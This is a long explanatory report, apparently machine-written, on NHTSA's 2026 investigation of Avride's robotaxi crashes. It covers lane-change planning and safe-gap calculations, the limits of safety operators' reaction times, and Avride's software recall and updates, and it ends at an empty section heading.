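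ODI evidently did not choose the crashes by severity. Air bags deployed in at least four Avride cars in the crashes it omitted and in none of those it cited, and its count of one injury incident leaves out the January crash in which two people alleged injuries. ODI did not use a simple cutoff date either, since Avride filed reports 14650 and 14653 in April and ODI cited only 14653. It also clearly did not exclude crashes on the grounds that Avride blamed someone else.

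The best remaining explanation is that ODI watched the footage and kept the crashes in which it thought the software should have done better. That would explain why it left out the red-light crash in Dallas and the January stop-sign crash. In both, another vehicle struck the side of an Avride car in an intersection, and braking might not have helped. It does not explain well why ODI kept the February stop-sign crash, which has the same features. NHTSA can also sort crashes without judging each one this way, as Wiacek (2026) did for the agency with 1,493 crashes in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*. The résumé does not explain ODI's method, and leaving a crash out does not clear the software.

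Avride's cars ran into something in half of ODI's 16 crashes, but in the larger set of 34, they did so under software control in only ten. The larger set also shows a smaller improvement over time. Such collisions fell from seven of seven to one of nine in ODI's list, compared with a fall from eight of 16 in December and January to two of 18 in February and March in the larger set, or three if the operator's reversing accident counts. Because the drop appears in both sets, ODI's choices did not create it, although the number of miles driven may also have changed.

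### The information request and the 21 incidents

ODI's next formal step was to issue information request PE26003-01 on 26 June 2026. Such a letter lets ODI get more detail than the short accounts that companies must file after a crash. The stated purpose of NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent to Waymo about its cars' behavior around school buses, was to find the scope of the problem and any similar incidents.

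In the recall report, Avride says ODI asked about 21 incidents and any others involving a set of "subject behaviors". The only one Avride quotes is changing lanes without yielding to nearby vehicles in the next lane that have the right of way. So ODI is asking whether the cars yield when they should, as well as how skillfully they change lanes. Because ODI also asked about other incidents, Avride may have had to account for crashes that the opening résumé omits.

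Avride replied on 7 August, six weeks later. To prepare its answer, it reviewed the incidents along with records of near misses and disengagements (when a car leaves autonomous mode). The crash-reporting order does not require companies to submit near misses, but NHTSA states in the order that it will consider non-crash incidents when it looks for defects. These records can show how often an operator had to intervene in a lane change like the ones that ended in collisions. Avride's review led to its August recall.

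Avride used the number 21 for both the opening of the case on 6 May and the June letter, which is hard to reconcile with the 16 crashes in the résumé. Counting revised reports separately does not explain the difference, since even all five versions of the pickup-door report would bring the total only to 20.

More likely, ODI added five incidents between May and June, and Avride then mistakenly gave the later total as the number when the case opened. Avride dates the 21 incidents to between December 2025 and April 2026, but the latest crashes in the résumé happened in March. If Avride's dates are crash dates, at least one of the added incidents happened in April.

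Two crashes in Dallas that month are candidates. In *Report 31101-14925* (2026), an Avride car had moved into the middle lane to get around a parked work truck. In *Report 31101-14926* (2026), an Avride car was approaching an intersection where it had no stop sign and another car had stopped. Nothing yet ties either crash to the 21. Avride wrote that the incidents were "reported" between those months, which could refer to filing dates rather than crash dates. In that case, all five could come from the crashes that ODI left out in May, and the list in the June letter would show which ones it had reconsidered.

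## How can a self-driving car steer into a vehicle beside it?

An automated driving system (ADS) changes lanes in a series of steps, and an error at any of them can make the car hit the vehicle beside it. Avride has not said which step went wrong when its cars moved sideways into another vehicle in three crashes, and it has published little about how its software plans a lane change. Other developers and academic researchers have described the process in more detail.

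### From detection to steering

An ADS first detects the vehicles around it and measures their positions and speeds. Avride's *Universal driver*, an undated page on the company's website, lists the car's sensors as five lidars (which measure distance with laser light), four radars and eleven cameras, and says the side lidars have no blind spots. But the software that interprets the sensor data can still miss a vehicle, assign it to the wrong lane or underestimate its length, and the car may then steer into an occupied space.

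The ADS then predicts where each vehicle will be over the next few seconds. *DriveFoundry* (2026), which describes a system for training driving software, gives the example of a car approaching from behind in the target lane that accelerates just as the self-driving car prepares to move over. The self-driving car should wait and reassess the gap, because the other car may get there sooner than predicted. If the ADS still predicts that the other car will stay behind, it may steer into the other car's side.

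Next, the planner, the part of the software that chooses the car's path, generates candidate paths. For a car behind a parked van, these might include moving over now, moving over after the next vehicle has passed, and waiting. If the planner doesn't generate the last two, it will have no safe path to choose, however well it ranks the candidates.

The planner scores each candidate for progress, comfort and risk. *Safe Autonomous Lane Changing* (Lu, Lin and Tian, 2025), for example, describes a lane-change planner that weighs smoothness, control effort and exposure to risk together. An error in this scoring could cause a crash. Suppose waiting behind the van carries a penalty of 5 points for delay, while moving over carries a penalty of 1 point for discomfort plus 100 times the probability of a collision. (Real planners penalize risk far more heavily.) If the planner estimates that probability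 at 2%, the penalty for moving over is 3 points, so it moves over. If the true probability is 10%, the penalty should have been 11 points and the planner should have waited.

Many systems then check the chosen path against fixed safety limits before the car follows it. This check can fail if the limits are too loose, or if it relies on the same faulty detection or prediction as the planner.

Finally, once the car starts to move over, the ADS has to keep deciding whether to continue. Bagnell (2024) explains in *AI Alignment* that the software in Aurora's self-driving trucks proposes and ranks new options many times per second. Aurora's *Making space for aggressive drivers on the highway* describes a truck on I-45 near Houston that had begun moving left when another driver made a last-minute lane change into the same space. The truck paused, let the other vehicle pass and completed its lane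 change. An ADS that commits to the maneuver too early, or detects the conflict too late, would hit the other vehicle.

A car can also steer into a vehicle beside it without planning a lane change, by swerving to avoid something else. Avride's recall covers this kind of abrupt steering. Bagnell writes that Aurora's ranking step prevents its trucks from causing one collision to avoid another.

### How small a gap is too small?

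*Aurora’s Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving* (Urmson, 2024) uses lane changes to show why simple rules are not enough for driving. The decision is easy when the next lane is empty or a vehicle is right alongside, but hard when the gap is so small that moving into it would encroach on the space another driver has left. If that driver slows slightly, they may be making room or slowing for some other reason.

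Developers can partly set how small a gap the planner accepts. A planner that demands large gaps gets stuck in city traffic. In low-speed tests of merging into an adjacent lane, the best of five planners in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) completed 75% of its merges, and the worst completed 37.5%. A planner that accepts small gaps gets through more often, but it relies on other drivers to yield. Accepting gaps that are too small would fit the "inappropriate assertiveness" that NHTSA suspects in Avride's software.

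Suppose a robotaxi moves into a lane where the vehicle behind is closing at 10 mph (4.5 m/s). The robotaxi holds its speed, and the other driver reacts after one second and then brakes at 4 m/s². The gap shrinks by 4.5 meters before the driver brakes and by another 4.5²/(2 × 4), or about 2.5 meters, before the two speeds match. The robotaxi therefore needs a gap of about 7 meters (23 feet) just to avoid a collision.

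Now suppose the planner predicts that the driver will see the turn signal and slow down early, reducing the closing speed to 5 mph by the time the robotaxi moves over. The required gap falls to 2.9 meters, so the planner accepts a 4-meter gap. If the driver does not slow down early, the vehicle closes that gap in 0.9 seconds and hits the robotaxi before the driver touches the brake.

The table shows how much the required gap depends on the prediction. The closing speed is 10 mph at first in every row.

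| What the vehicle behind does | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| Brakes as soon as the robotaxi moves over | 2.5 m (8 ft) |
| Slows to a 5 mph closing speed beforehand, then brakes after 1 second | 2.9 m (9 ft) |
| Brakes after 1 second | 7.0 m (23 ft) |
| Speeds up at 2 m/s² for 1 second, then brakes | 10.8 m (35 ft) |
| Brakes after 2 seconds | 11.5 m (38 ft) |

A driver could plausibly speed up. *Safety Challenges for Autonomous Vehicles in the Absence of Connectivity* (2020) includes, in its worst case for merging onto a freeway, a driver behind who accelerates until they realize that the self-driving car is merging.

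Human drivers often accept gaps of around 7 meters. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) analyzes 3,878 cut-ins recorded by Waymo's cars. The median gap was 7.6 meters when people cut in front of a Waymo car and 9.6 meters in front of another human driver. These figures do not show that 7 meters is safe in the worked example, because the drivers cutting in were typically going faster than the vehicle behind them, so the gap was opening rather than closing. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that people take smaller gaps in front of a Waymo car because they expect it to brake smoothly and reliably. There is less reason to expect such braking from a human driver when a robotaxi cuts in.

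### Rules for a safe distance

A planner can use a formula to calculate the distance it needs under stated assumptions, instead of predicting what another driver will probably do. The best-known set of such formulas is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and self-driving technology, and described in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS turns five "common sense" rules into mathematics, including not cutting in recklessly, treating right-of-way as "given, not taken", and avoiding a crash whenever a car can do so without causing another.

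For two cars going in the same direction, the minimum safe distance is

*d* = *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v* + *a*ρ)²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*B*),

or zero if the result is negative. Here *v* is the speed of the rear car, *u* is the speed of the front car and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate by up to *a* during that time and then brakes by at least *b*, while the front car may brake by up to *B*.

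RSS requires a longer gap than the worked example because it allows for the front car braking hard. Suppose the robotaxi is going 20 mph and the vehicle behind is going 30 mph, so the closing speed is still 10 mph. With ρ at 1 second, *a* at zero, *b* at 4 m/s² and *B* at 8 m/s², the safe distance is about 31 meters (100 feet) instead of 7 meters. Gaps that long are rare in busy city traffic.

The choice of assumptions therefore matters as much as the formula. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that if *B* were unlimited, every car would have to treat the one ahead as stationary, and traffic could not flow normally. They also reject a rule that a car may change lanes only if it disturbs no one else, because that would block traffic. They want regulators to set reasonable values.

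When two vehicles are side by side, the distance along the road is already unsafe, so RSS relies on the sideways distance between them. If that gap becomes too small, a car moving toward the other must stop its sideways movement. A robotaxi moving sideways at 1 m/s that takes half a second to respond and then slows its sideways movement at 1 m/s² would travel 1 meter closer to the other vehicle before stopping that movement. This calculation leaves out the extra sideways acceleration and small margin in the full RSS formula. Two cars 1.9 meters wide, each centered in an 11-foot lane, are only about 1.5 meters apart, so the ADS would have to detect the error within the first half meter of sideways movement to avoid a collision.

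### When predictions are overconfident

Predictions are well calibrated if their probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. If an ADS gives a 90% chance that drivers will yield in a given kind of situation, about nine in ten should do so. If only six in ten do, the ADS is overconfident and will move into gaps it should not enter.

Lane changes make this problem worse because other drivers respond to the car's movements. Quan, Falcone and Sjöberg (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Predictive Environmental Control Barrier Function for Emergency Lane Change*, note that these responses largely determine whether a lane change is feasible in dense traffic. A planner that ignores them will be too cautious, but one that includes them may approve a lane change only because it predicts the other driver will yield. Quan and colleagues therefore add a safety allowance for errors in the predicted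 response, which the system updates as it drives.

The merging study with the five planners also tested them on a highway on-ramp, with 20 runs for each. Three planners made overly optimistic predictions of how the approaching vehicle would respond to their movements, and they collided in 15% to 25% of their runs. The study's own method correctly inferred when the other vehicle would not yield and waited until the lane was safe. The results are direct evidence that overly optimistic predictions can cause collisions during a merge, although each of the three planners collided only three to five times.

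Overconfidence can begin before the prediction step. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) cites earlier work showing that a system becomes overconfident if it treats uncertain inputs as exact. In an example from *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (2026), a model did not predict that a vehicle following nearby might turn right, so the planner using it did not account for the risk of a collision. With a better-calibrated model, the same planner accounted for the risk and adjusted its path.

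Making the software less sure of everything does not solve the problem. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026) reports that underconfidence can make a robot freeze or even encourage unsafe behavior. If the software spreads its estimate of another vehicle's position over a very wide area, the probability that the vehicle will be at any particular spot may fall below the planner's limit, so the planner accepts a dangerous path. Good calibration, however, could make robotaxi rides slower. In tests using recordings of pedestrians, *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026) found that better-calibrated predictions moderately increased travel time and path length because the planner sometimes took a detour or waited.

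### Checks on a learned planner

Learned software can assign high confidence to a wrong output, so many developers add a separate check. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) describes one such system, SafetyNet, which can change a neural network's planned path if the path is physically impossible, breaks traffic rules or is likely to end in a collision. Waymo also has a separate onboard layer that checks every path its driving software proposes. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes this layer as AI-based and says it applies physical limits and traffic laws.

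*Mosaic* (2026) describes two planners with a safety check that makes the car brake hard if it predicts an at-fault collision within two seconds, but only when the car is going less than 5 m/s (11 mph). *Mosaic* replaces this with a shared check that works at any speed and rejects an unsafe plan in favor of the next best one. But the new check still assumes that other vehicles will hold a constant speed. If a vehicle in the next lane accelerates at 2 m/s², after two seconds it will be 4 meters ahead of its predicted position, which is most of the gap in the worked example.

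*AutoAgent0* (2026) combines several rules in a driving simulator, including a lane-keeping rule that tests whether a path ends within 1.5 meters of the center of the nearest driving lane. A path into an occupied lane could pass that test, so the system also needs a collision check. The planner gives the car's position every half second. At a closing speed of 10 mph, the gap to another vehicle shrinks by more than 2 meters in that time, so a check using only those points could miss a brief contact. The collision checker fills in points every tenth of a second.

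The main collision rule in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) checks for obstacles along the planned path instead of in a fixed box ahead of the car, mainly to avoid needless braking for parked cars. This should also help in a lane change, because a box covering only the current lane would miss a vehicle beside the car.

### What Avride has disclosed

In *Universal driver*, Avride says that neural networks help predict what other road users intend to do, and that the system then chooses a speed, acceleration and trajectory based on safety and comfort. *Universal driver* does not give a minimum gap or mention a separate safety check.

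Avride advertised for a *Senior Software Engineer* to lead work on lane changing, including machine-learning tools to improve it, and to "identify and resolve issues" in the process. The engineer would also build a searchable index of more than 10 million driving scenes. A second advertisement, for a *Senior Software Developer*, covers the geometry of the car's path, which it treats as a separate component. These advertisements suggest that Avride uses machine learning for lane changes but divides planning among several components, rather than having one neural network do everything from sensing to steering. Both are undated, so they may not describe the software running when the crashes happened.

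*Shifts* (2021) includes 600,000 driving scenes collected by Yandex's self-driving group, Avride's predecessor, to test how well prediction software copes with unfamiliar conditions. According to the paper, fleets often face such conditions when they start operating in new places. The first two lane-change crashes happened in the month Avride's Dallas service opened, but no public evidence shows that unfamiliar conditions contributed to them.

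The only official explanation is one sentence in Avride's recall report to NHTSA, in which the company blames "scenario-dependent constraints" and says that the automated driving system (ADS) could make inaccurate sideways maneuvers "with high confidence". That could equally mean confidence in a prediction of how nearby traffic would move, in a judgment that the lane was empty, or in the choice of path. Avride's remedy added limits on sideways maneuvers and blocked lane changes when the software identified a potential conflict. The remedy does not show which step failed, because a stricter final check can stop a bad lane change whichever earlier step produced it.

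## Why did the safety operators not prevent the crashes?

Avride has only partly explained why the operators did not prevent the crashes. In May 2026 it declined to tell TechCrunch why they had not intervened, and according to The Autopian it did not want to say whether they could have stopped the crashes. In its August recall report to NHTSA, Avride wrote that a faulty sideways move could come "with limited warning", whether or not the turn signal was on, which left the operator "inadequate time to intervene effectively".

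That explanation fits the three crashes in which an Avride car changed lanes into another vehicle, but not the dumpster, the pickup door or the three rear-end collisions, where the operator could see an obstacle or another vehicle ahead. In its short accounts, Avride mentions the operator doing something only in the tow-truck crash, where the operator braked.

### How long a takeover takes

To rescue the car, an operator has to notice a problem, decide that the ADS will not deal with it, and move a hand or foot. The car then needs time to respond. *Adaptive neuro-fuzzy risk index for safe and interpretable lane-change decisions* (2026) divides a takeover into three stages and adds them up:

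*T*total = *T*1 + *T*2 + *T*3.

To take over, a safety operator must look at the road and reach for the wheel, start steering or braking, and then steady the car. The takeover can work only if these steps together take no longer than the time left before the car gets too close to the hazard.

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles on the subject in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. They define takeover time as the interval between the car's request for help and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking, so it leaves out the last stage. They calculated an average of 1.14 seconds across 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers, whose individual averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Another set of 520 cases from the literature averaged 2.72 seconds. Some drivers need far longer than average, so a system designed around the average gives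 them too little time.

These figures come from research on cars that let the driver do something else until the car asks for help. An Avride operator should already be watching the road, which ought to save time. But until Avride began adding a collision warning in July 2026, the operator may have had to spot a bad lane change without an alarm.

*Exploring the impact of display types of information about autonomous driving* (2025) comes closer to that situation because it measured reactions from the first visible sign of trouble. When a vehicle in the right lane drifted into the participants' lane, mean reaction times ranged from 0.44 to 1.07 seconds across the groups. In other scenes, the mean was as high as 2.07 seconds. Each group had only six participants, and people in an experiment tend to expect something to happen.

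### How long a lane change allows

Suppose again that two cars are side by side in 11-foot lanes, with a gap *D* of about 1.45 meters between them. One car starts moving toward the other with a steady sideways acceleration *a*. If its operator steers back hard enough to slow the sideways movement at *b* = 3 m/s², the last moment to act is

*t* = √(2*D* / (*a*(1 + *a*/*b*))).

The table gives times in seconds from the start of the sideways movement.

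| Sideways acceleration | Car reaches the lane line | Last moment to correct | Contact if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s² (gentle) | 1.70 | 2.23 | 2.41 |
| 1 m/s² | 1.20 | 1.48 | 1.70 |
| 2 m/s² (abrupt) | 0.85 | 0.93 | 1.20 |

An operator who responds to the first sideways movement in 1.14 seconds can prevent the collision in the first two cases but not in the third. An operator who takes 2.72 seconds is too late in all three. An operator who waits to see whether the car crosses the line has about half a second left in the gentle case and less than a tenth of a second in the abrupt one.

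The car's first movement may not look wrong to the operator. In the December crash with the van, the Avride car had good reason to move left because a parked pickup was blocking its lane. The operator had to realize that the car was moving at the wrong time.

A warning helps only if the driver has time to react. In the real-vehicle tests in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025), two cars that were about to leave their lane gave drivers an average of 0.56 and 0.47 seconds' notice to take over, and few drivers could react that quickly.

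Avride's explanation is therefore plausible for an abrupt swerve. It is less convincing for a planned lane change, since an operator who sees the turn signal can check the next lane before the car moves. Avride has not said how long its cars signaled before the three crashes. The van was beside the car and most of the heavy truck was ahead of it, so a watchful operator could probably have seen both. In the February crash, the car was going 2 mph, so an operator who took a full second to brake would still have stopped it in about 3 feet.

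Platform Aeronaut's *Report 31101-15587* (2026) describes another maneuver that the operator could hardly have expected. In June, an Avride car in the middle lane of a one-way street in Dallas began to turn left, which that lane did not allow, with an SUV immediately to its left. The vehicles touched at 4 mph, without damage. Avride did not mention any action by the operator. An operator expecting the car to go straight through the intersection would have had to notice the turn and stop it almost at once.

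### Watching a car that usually gets it right

The operators had more time to react to stationary objects. The car that hit the dumpster was going 17 mph, or 25 feet per second. With a takeover time of 1.14 seconds and hard braking, the operator needed about 42 feet to stop the car. A dumpster is normally visible from much farther away, but at 42 feet the operator may not have been able to tell whether the car would steer around it.

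Operators learn from experience to wait when the car seems to be reacting late, because it usually handles the situation. Taking over every time would also make it hard to learn what the software can do. On the rare occasion when the car does not handle the situation, the delay leaves the operator too little time to intervene. An ordinary driver has no reason to wait for the car to react.

Operators' attention also fades over time. Liang and colleagues list prolonged passive monitoring as a cause of fatigue, which can occur without drowsiness and leaves a person with less mental capacity to understand what is happening on the road. Avride's operators spend part of their long shifts driving by hand, which should reduce this fatigue.

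Better software makes the operator's job harder in one respect, because emergencies become rarer and the operator may be less ready for each one. Suppose a car needs its operator to intervene once every 2,000 miles, and the operator supervises 100 miles per shift. The operator will go 20 shifts between emergencies on average. If the software becomes ten times better, the average rises to 200 shifts, which is most of a working year.

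The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers, calls the resulting overreliance "automation complacency". In 2026, it recommended that new cars with Level 2 driver assistance have monitoring systems that warn drivers about repeated short glances away from the road and distinguish watching the road from looking at a phone in the same line of sight. NTSB's *Highway Investigation Report HIR-26-02* (2026) covers fatal crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia in which, according to the recorded data, neither the driver nor the partial automation braked or steered just before impact. These crashes are only loosely comparable with Avride's because they involved private drivers and the report lists alcohol among the safety issues.

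### The death in Tempe

The best-known failure of a safety operator happened in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. A Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own experimental ADS struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across the road at night. The NTSB published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

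The ADS detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path, according to Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*. Video from inside the car showed the operator looking toward the bottom of the center console, where she had put her phone. Fortune (2019) reported that she was watching a video. She had been operating the car for about 19 minutes, so attention can lapse even without a long shift.

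The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road because her phone distracted her. It also blamed Uber for overseeing its operators ineffectively and doing too little to prevent complacency. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each test car from two to one, and its self-driving unit had no formal safety plan, Fortune noted.

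The street was lit, and 5.6 seconds is about twice the average takeover time in published studies, so an operator watching the road would probably have had time to react. By contrast, Avride's recall report describes an operator who may be watching but has too little time to react. Nothing published so far suggests that an Avride operator was using a phone, but Avride has not published evidence of where its operators were looking in the 16 crashes.

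### What NHTSA's newer data show

*Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026) presents NHTSA's analysis of 1,493 crashes between July 2021 and June 2025 in which an ADS was engaged at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash. Going by the yearly figures for light vehicles, roughly 400 of these crashes happened with a safety driver on board. The ADS was still engaged at impact in about two-thirds of those 400 crashes, and the driver had deliberately switched it off in about a fifth.

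Many operators did not take over before a crash, but taking over would often not have helped. For example, when another car hits a stationary robotaxi from behind, the operator may have nowhere to move it.

Sideswipes between vehicles going in the same direction are more relevant to Avride. Espeland counted 303 of them.

| State of the automated car at impact | It struck the other vehicle | The other vehicle struck it |
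|---|---|---|
| ADS engaged, no safety driver | 8 | 234 |
| ADS engaged, safety driver on board | 1 | 29 |
| Safety driver had switched the ADS off | 8 | 16 |
| Safety driver on board, ADS not engaged | 1 | 6 |

With the ADS engaged, the automated car was the striking vehicle in about 3% of these crashes, with or without a safety driver. The drivers may still have made a difference. Companies usually remove them once the software is good enough, so the cars with drivers ran different software from those without, and the table omits collisions that a driver prevented.

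The share was one-third after a deliberate takeover. Some of those drivers may have taken over too late to avoid a collision, while others may have caused one by their own driving. The table does not distinguish between these explanations, and Espeland made no safety claims from the data.

Across all the companies, the table also contains only one sideswipe in four years in which a supervised ADS struck the other vehicle. Between December 2025 and February 2026, Avride's cars had three lane-change collisions that look much the same. NHTSA's analysts might have classified them differently, but on this evidence such crashes are unusual for a supervised ADS.

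### When Avride's operators did act

Avride reported at least three crashes that happened after the safety operator took over, none of them among the 16 that ODI cited. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 31101-14203* (2026) describes one in Dallas in March. An Avride car had begun a left turn from a stop sign but hesitated because an SUV was approaching. The operator took over, stopped and reversed. A Jeep behind the car had also started into the intersection, without stopping at the sign according to Avride, and the back of the Avride car and the front of the Jeep collided at 2 mph.

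In the February reversing crash in Austin, other vehicles had blocked the Avride car's way through an intersection and left it stopped at the crosswalk, according to the report on Platform Aeronaut. To let pedestrians cross, the operator backed up at 1 mph and hit the car behind.

The third operator took over while entering a Dallas intersection on a green light. The ADS had planned to go straight, but the operator turned left into a street where a temporary sign closed off the right lane, and hit the sign at 13 mph. Avride did not explain the takeover in Platform Aeronaut's *Report 31101-14652* (2026).

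In these accounts, the ADS had hesitated, was stuck or was following its planned route, and was not about to hit anything. The operators crashed while driving the car themselves, twice in reverse, with little time to check what was around them. Takeovers may be much safer than these cases suggest, because the successful ones do not appear in crash reports.

### The duck in Austin

On 31 March 2026, an Avride car killed a duck near Mueller Lake Park in Austin. The car was in autonomous mode with an operator on board, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1678*. In Axios' *Residents say self-driving car killed duck in Mueller* (2026), a resident, Lewis Pierce, said the car did not slow down or stop after hitting the duck. He also said it had run a stop sign and nearly hit his vehicle. Avride denied this and said the car had stopped fully at every relevant sign.

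Avride paused testing around the lake. In a statement to FOX 7 Austin, reported in *Mueller residents upset after self-driving car runs over, kills duck*, the company said it had temporarily excluded certain streets and was looking at technical ways to prevent similar incidents. It had also given its safety personnel "additional guidance", which it described as part of its standard review process.

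A duck is small and low to the ground, and a human driver might not have seen it either. Espeland's data include 21 frontal collisions with pedestrians or animals, four of them with a safety driver on board and the ADS engaged. If Pierce's account is right, the car drove on after hitting the duck, which is more telling than the collision itself. The operator either did not notice the impact or saw no need to stop, and Avride has not said which.

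### Two ways to read the record

One reading of the 16 crashes is that safety operators make an early robotaxi service safer than its software alone, because they catch most of the software's mistakes and the public sees only the rest. Another is that the software must be worse than its crash record suggests, since it crashed this often even with someone ready to step in. The two readings are compatible, because if the operators caught many mistakes, the software needed them a great deal.

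Suppose the software makes *N* errors that would cause a crash, the operators catch a fraction *p* of them, and the operators' own takeovers cause *m* crashes. The total is then

crashes = *N*(1 − *p*) + *m*.

In the larger set of 34 Avride crashes from December to March, the car ran into something under software control ten times. If the operators caught none of the software's errors, it made ten, if they caught half, it made 20, and if they caught 99%, it made 1,000. The crash reports are consistent with any of these figures, and the difference matters greatly for Avride's plan to start removing operators in 2027.

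Avride told The Autopian that incidents had steadily declined relative to mileage. That decline alone does not show that the software improved, because more alert operators would also reduce crashes, and that benefit would end when the operators left.

Avride's logs could narrow the range. For the crashes, they could show when the turn signal came on, when the car began to move sideways, and when the operator touched the wheel or brake. Video of the operator, if Avride records it, would show whether the operator was watching. For the takeovers, engineers could replay the recorded traffic in a simulator and let the ADS continue, to estimate how many would have ended in a crash. Dividing that number by the miles driven would give a rough crash rate for the software on its own.

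Avride has at least some of these records, since it reviewed disengagements and near misses before the recall. A count of disengagements would be a poor substitute for the replays, because the count falls both when the software improves and when the operators become too trusting. If near misses in which nobody took over became more common as disengagements fell, the operators were probably letting more of the software's mistakes go uncorrected.

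## What did Avride recall, and did the updates fix it?

Avride recalled the driving software on 223 vehicles because it could steer a car into the next lane without yielding to a vehicle already there. The company says it had fixed the problem by 27 April 2026, almost four months before it filed the recall. Its crash reports give reason to doubt this, because once in April and once in June, a car that appears to have had the corrected software moved sideways into a vehicle beside it.

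### What Avride told NHTSA

The recall, numbered 26E059, applies to software that Avride installed from 1 October 2024 until its release of 14 July 2026. In its report to NHTSA, Avride estimated that all 223 vehicles had the defect. It called them "retrofitted test vehicles", although those in Dallas carry paying passengers.

Avride called the defect the "lateral-maneuver condition". It covers any move into an adjacent lane without yielding or leaving enough room, including abrupt steering in response to a developing conflict with other traffic. Avride mentioned no abrupt steering in its accounts of the 16 crashes, so it probably found examples of it in its records of near misses and disengagements.

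Avride explained the failure in one sentence, saying that "scenario-dependent constraints" could lead to inaccurate maneuvers made "with high confidence". This suggests that the software failed only in certain traffic situations, but Avride did not list them. Without that list, an outside engineer cannot recreate the failure or test whether an update removed it.

Avride answered NHTSA's information request on 7 August. On 13 August its Safety Team finished reviewing the incidents, identified the condition and concluded that earlier updates had already dealt with it. The team took the matter to the Safety Board, which decided the same day to notify NHTSA. Avride filed its report on 19 August.

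NHTSA requires manufacturers to report a safety defect within five working days of deciding that one exists. Avride filed on the fourth working day. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*, an entry in an online incident register, dates the recall to 20 August, which was the fifth. Avride met the deadline on either date.

However, the company largely controls when the five days begin. Avride released the first of the updates it credits with the fix on 5 January, and it said in May that it had made changes after each reported incident. Avride was therefore correcting the behavior seven months before its board treated it as a safety defect. The company explains that only the summer review looked at the incidents together, alongside disengagements and near misses. A company could reasonably miss a pattern in a few minor collisions,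 but two of these happened in the same city in the same month, and in both the car changed lanes into a vehicle that was staying in its lane.

### Why recall software that is no longer in use?

A manufacturer has to report a safety defect even after fixing it in every vehicle, so Avride wrote that the circumstances before the updates "warranted" a report. In December 2025, Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, similarly recalled software that it had already replaced on all its public-road vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090*.

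Without this duty, a company that can update its whole fleet remotely could fix every defect quietly, and the public might never learn of them. The recall also puts Avride under continuing supervision. NHTSA's letter of 26 August acknowledging the recall, *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Vehicle Movement* (2026), requires eight quarterly status reports and then three annual ones. The schedule starts with the quarter in which a company notifies its purchasers, but Avride has none, so the start date is unclear. If the first report covers the quarter that ended in September, it was due by 30 October 2026, and the last will be due around July 2031.

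The recall involved no letters to owners or repairs by dealers, because Avride owns and operates every affected car and has never offered the ADS for sale. Avride did not have to tell past passengers about the recall.

Neither Avride nor NHTSA advised anyone to stop using the cars. The words "Do Not Drive" and "Park Outside" appear in the filing beside the heading "Consumer Advisories", but they are labels for two options on NHTSA's form. NHTSA's letter contains no such warning, and Vehicle Safety Recalls' *Avride Inc. Safety Recalls*, a page compiled from federal data, lists no "Do Not Drive" alerts for the company.

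### Three updates and a warning

Avride credits the fix to three software releases, RC-01-05, RC-01-23 and RC-03-26, which it says it issued between 5 January and 26 March. It finished installing the last one on 27 April.

Together the releases limited the car's lateral maneuvers, enforced "target-lane restrictions" and stopped the car from changing lanes when the software identified a potential conflict with other traffic. Avride did not say which release made each change, and it did not define target-lane restrictions, which may be rules about which lanes the car can enter.

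The block on lane changes works only if the software identifies a conflict, and Avride says the cause of the problem was software that had high confidence in wrong conclusions. If the ADS misses a pickup in the next lane, or wrongly predicts that the pickup will drop back, it may find no conflict and change lanes anyway. A rule that bars certain maneuvers outright would still work in that case, so the other two measures may matter more, but Avride has not published enough detail to tell.

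A fourth release, RC-07-14, warns the safety operator of a possible collision during a lateral maneuver. Avride wrote that it added the warning "should the lateral-maneuver behavior ever reoccur". The warning helps only if the operator has time to react, and in the earlier example of an abrupt swerve, an operator with an average response time acted too late. Avride did not state how much notice the operator gets, or whether the warning relies on the same detection and prediction as the lane change. If it does, an ADS that wrongly classifies the lane as clear may give no warning.

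The warning is also a temporary safeguard, because the software will have to prevent these collisions by itself once Avride removes the operators.

### Did every car get the warning?

Avride had installed RC-07-14 on 60% of the fleet, or about 134 cars, by 8 August and aimed to update the rest by 31 August. If installation began on 14 July and continued at the same pace, Avride would have finished around 25 August, so the target was realistic.

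Avride promised NHTSA an amended report giving the date it finished the updates, but there is no public sign of one. As of 5 December 2026, the Machine Record's timeline ended with the August recall. That is weak evidence that Avride missed its target, because the register may be missing a report that the company filed. The register also contains errors, such as matching the investigation to a May crash in Austin that was not among the 16. NHTSA wrote that all affected vehicles "will be updated by August 31, 2026", but it wrote this five days before the deadline, so it was repeating Avride's plan and not confirming that the work was done.

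### Which software had the defect?

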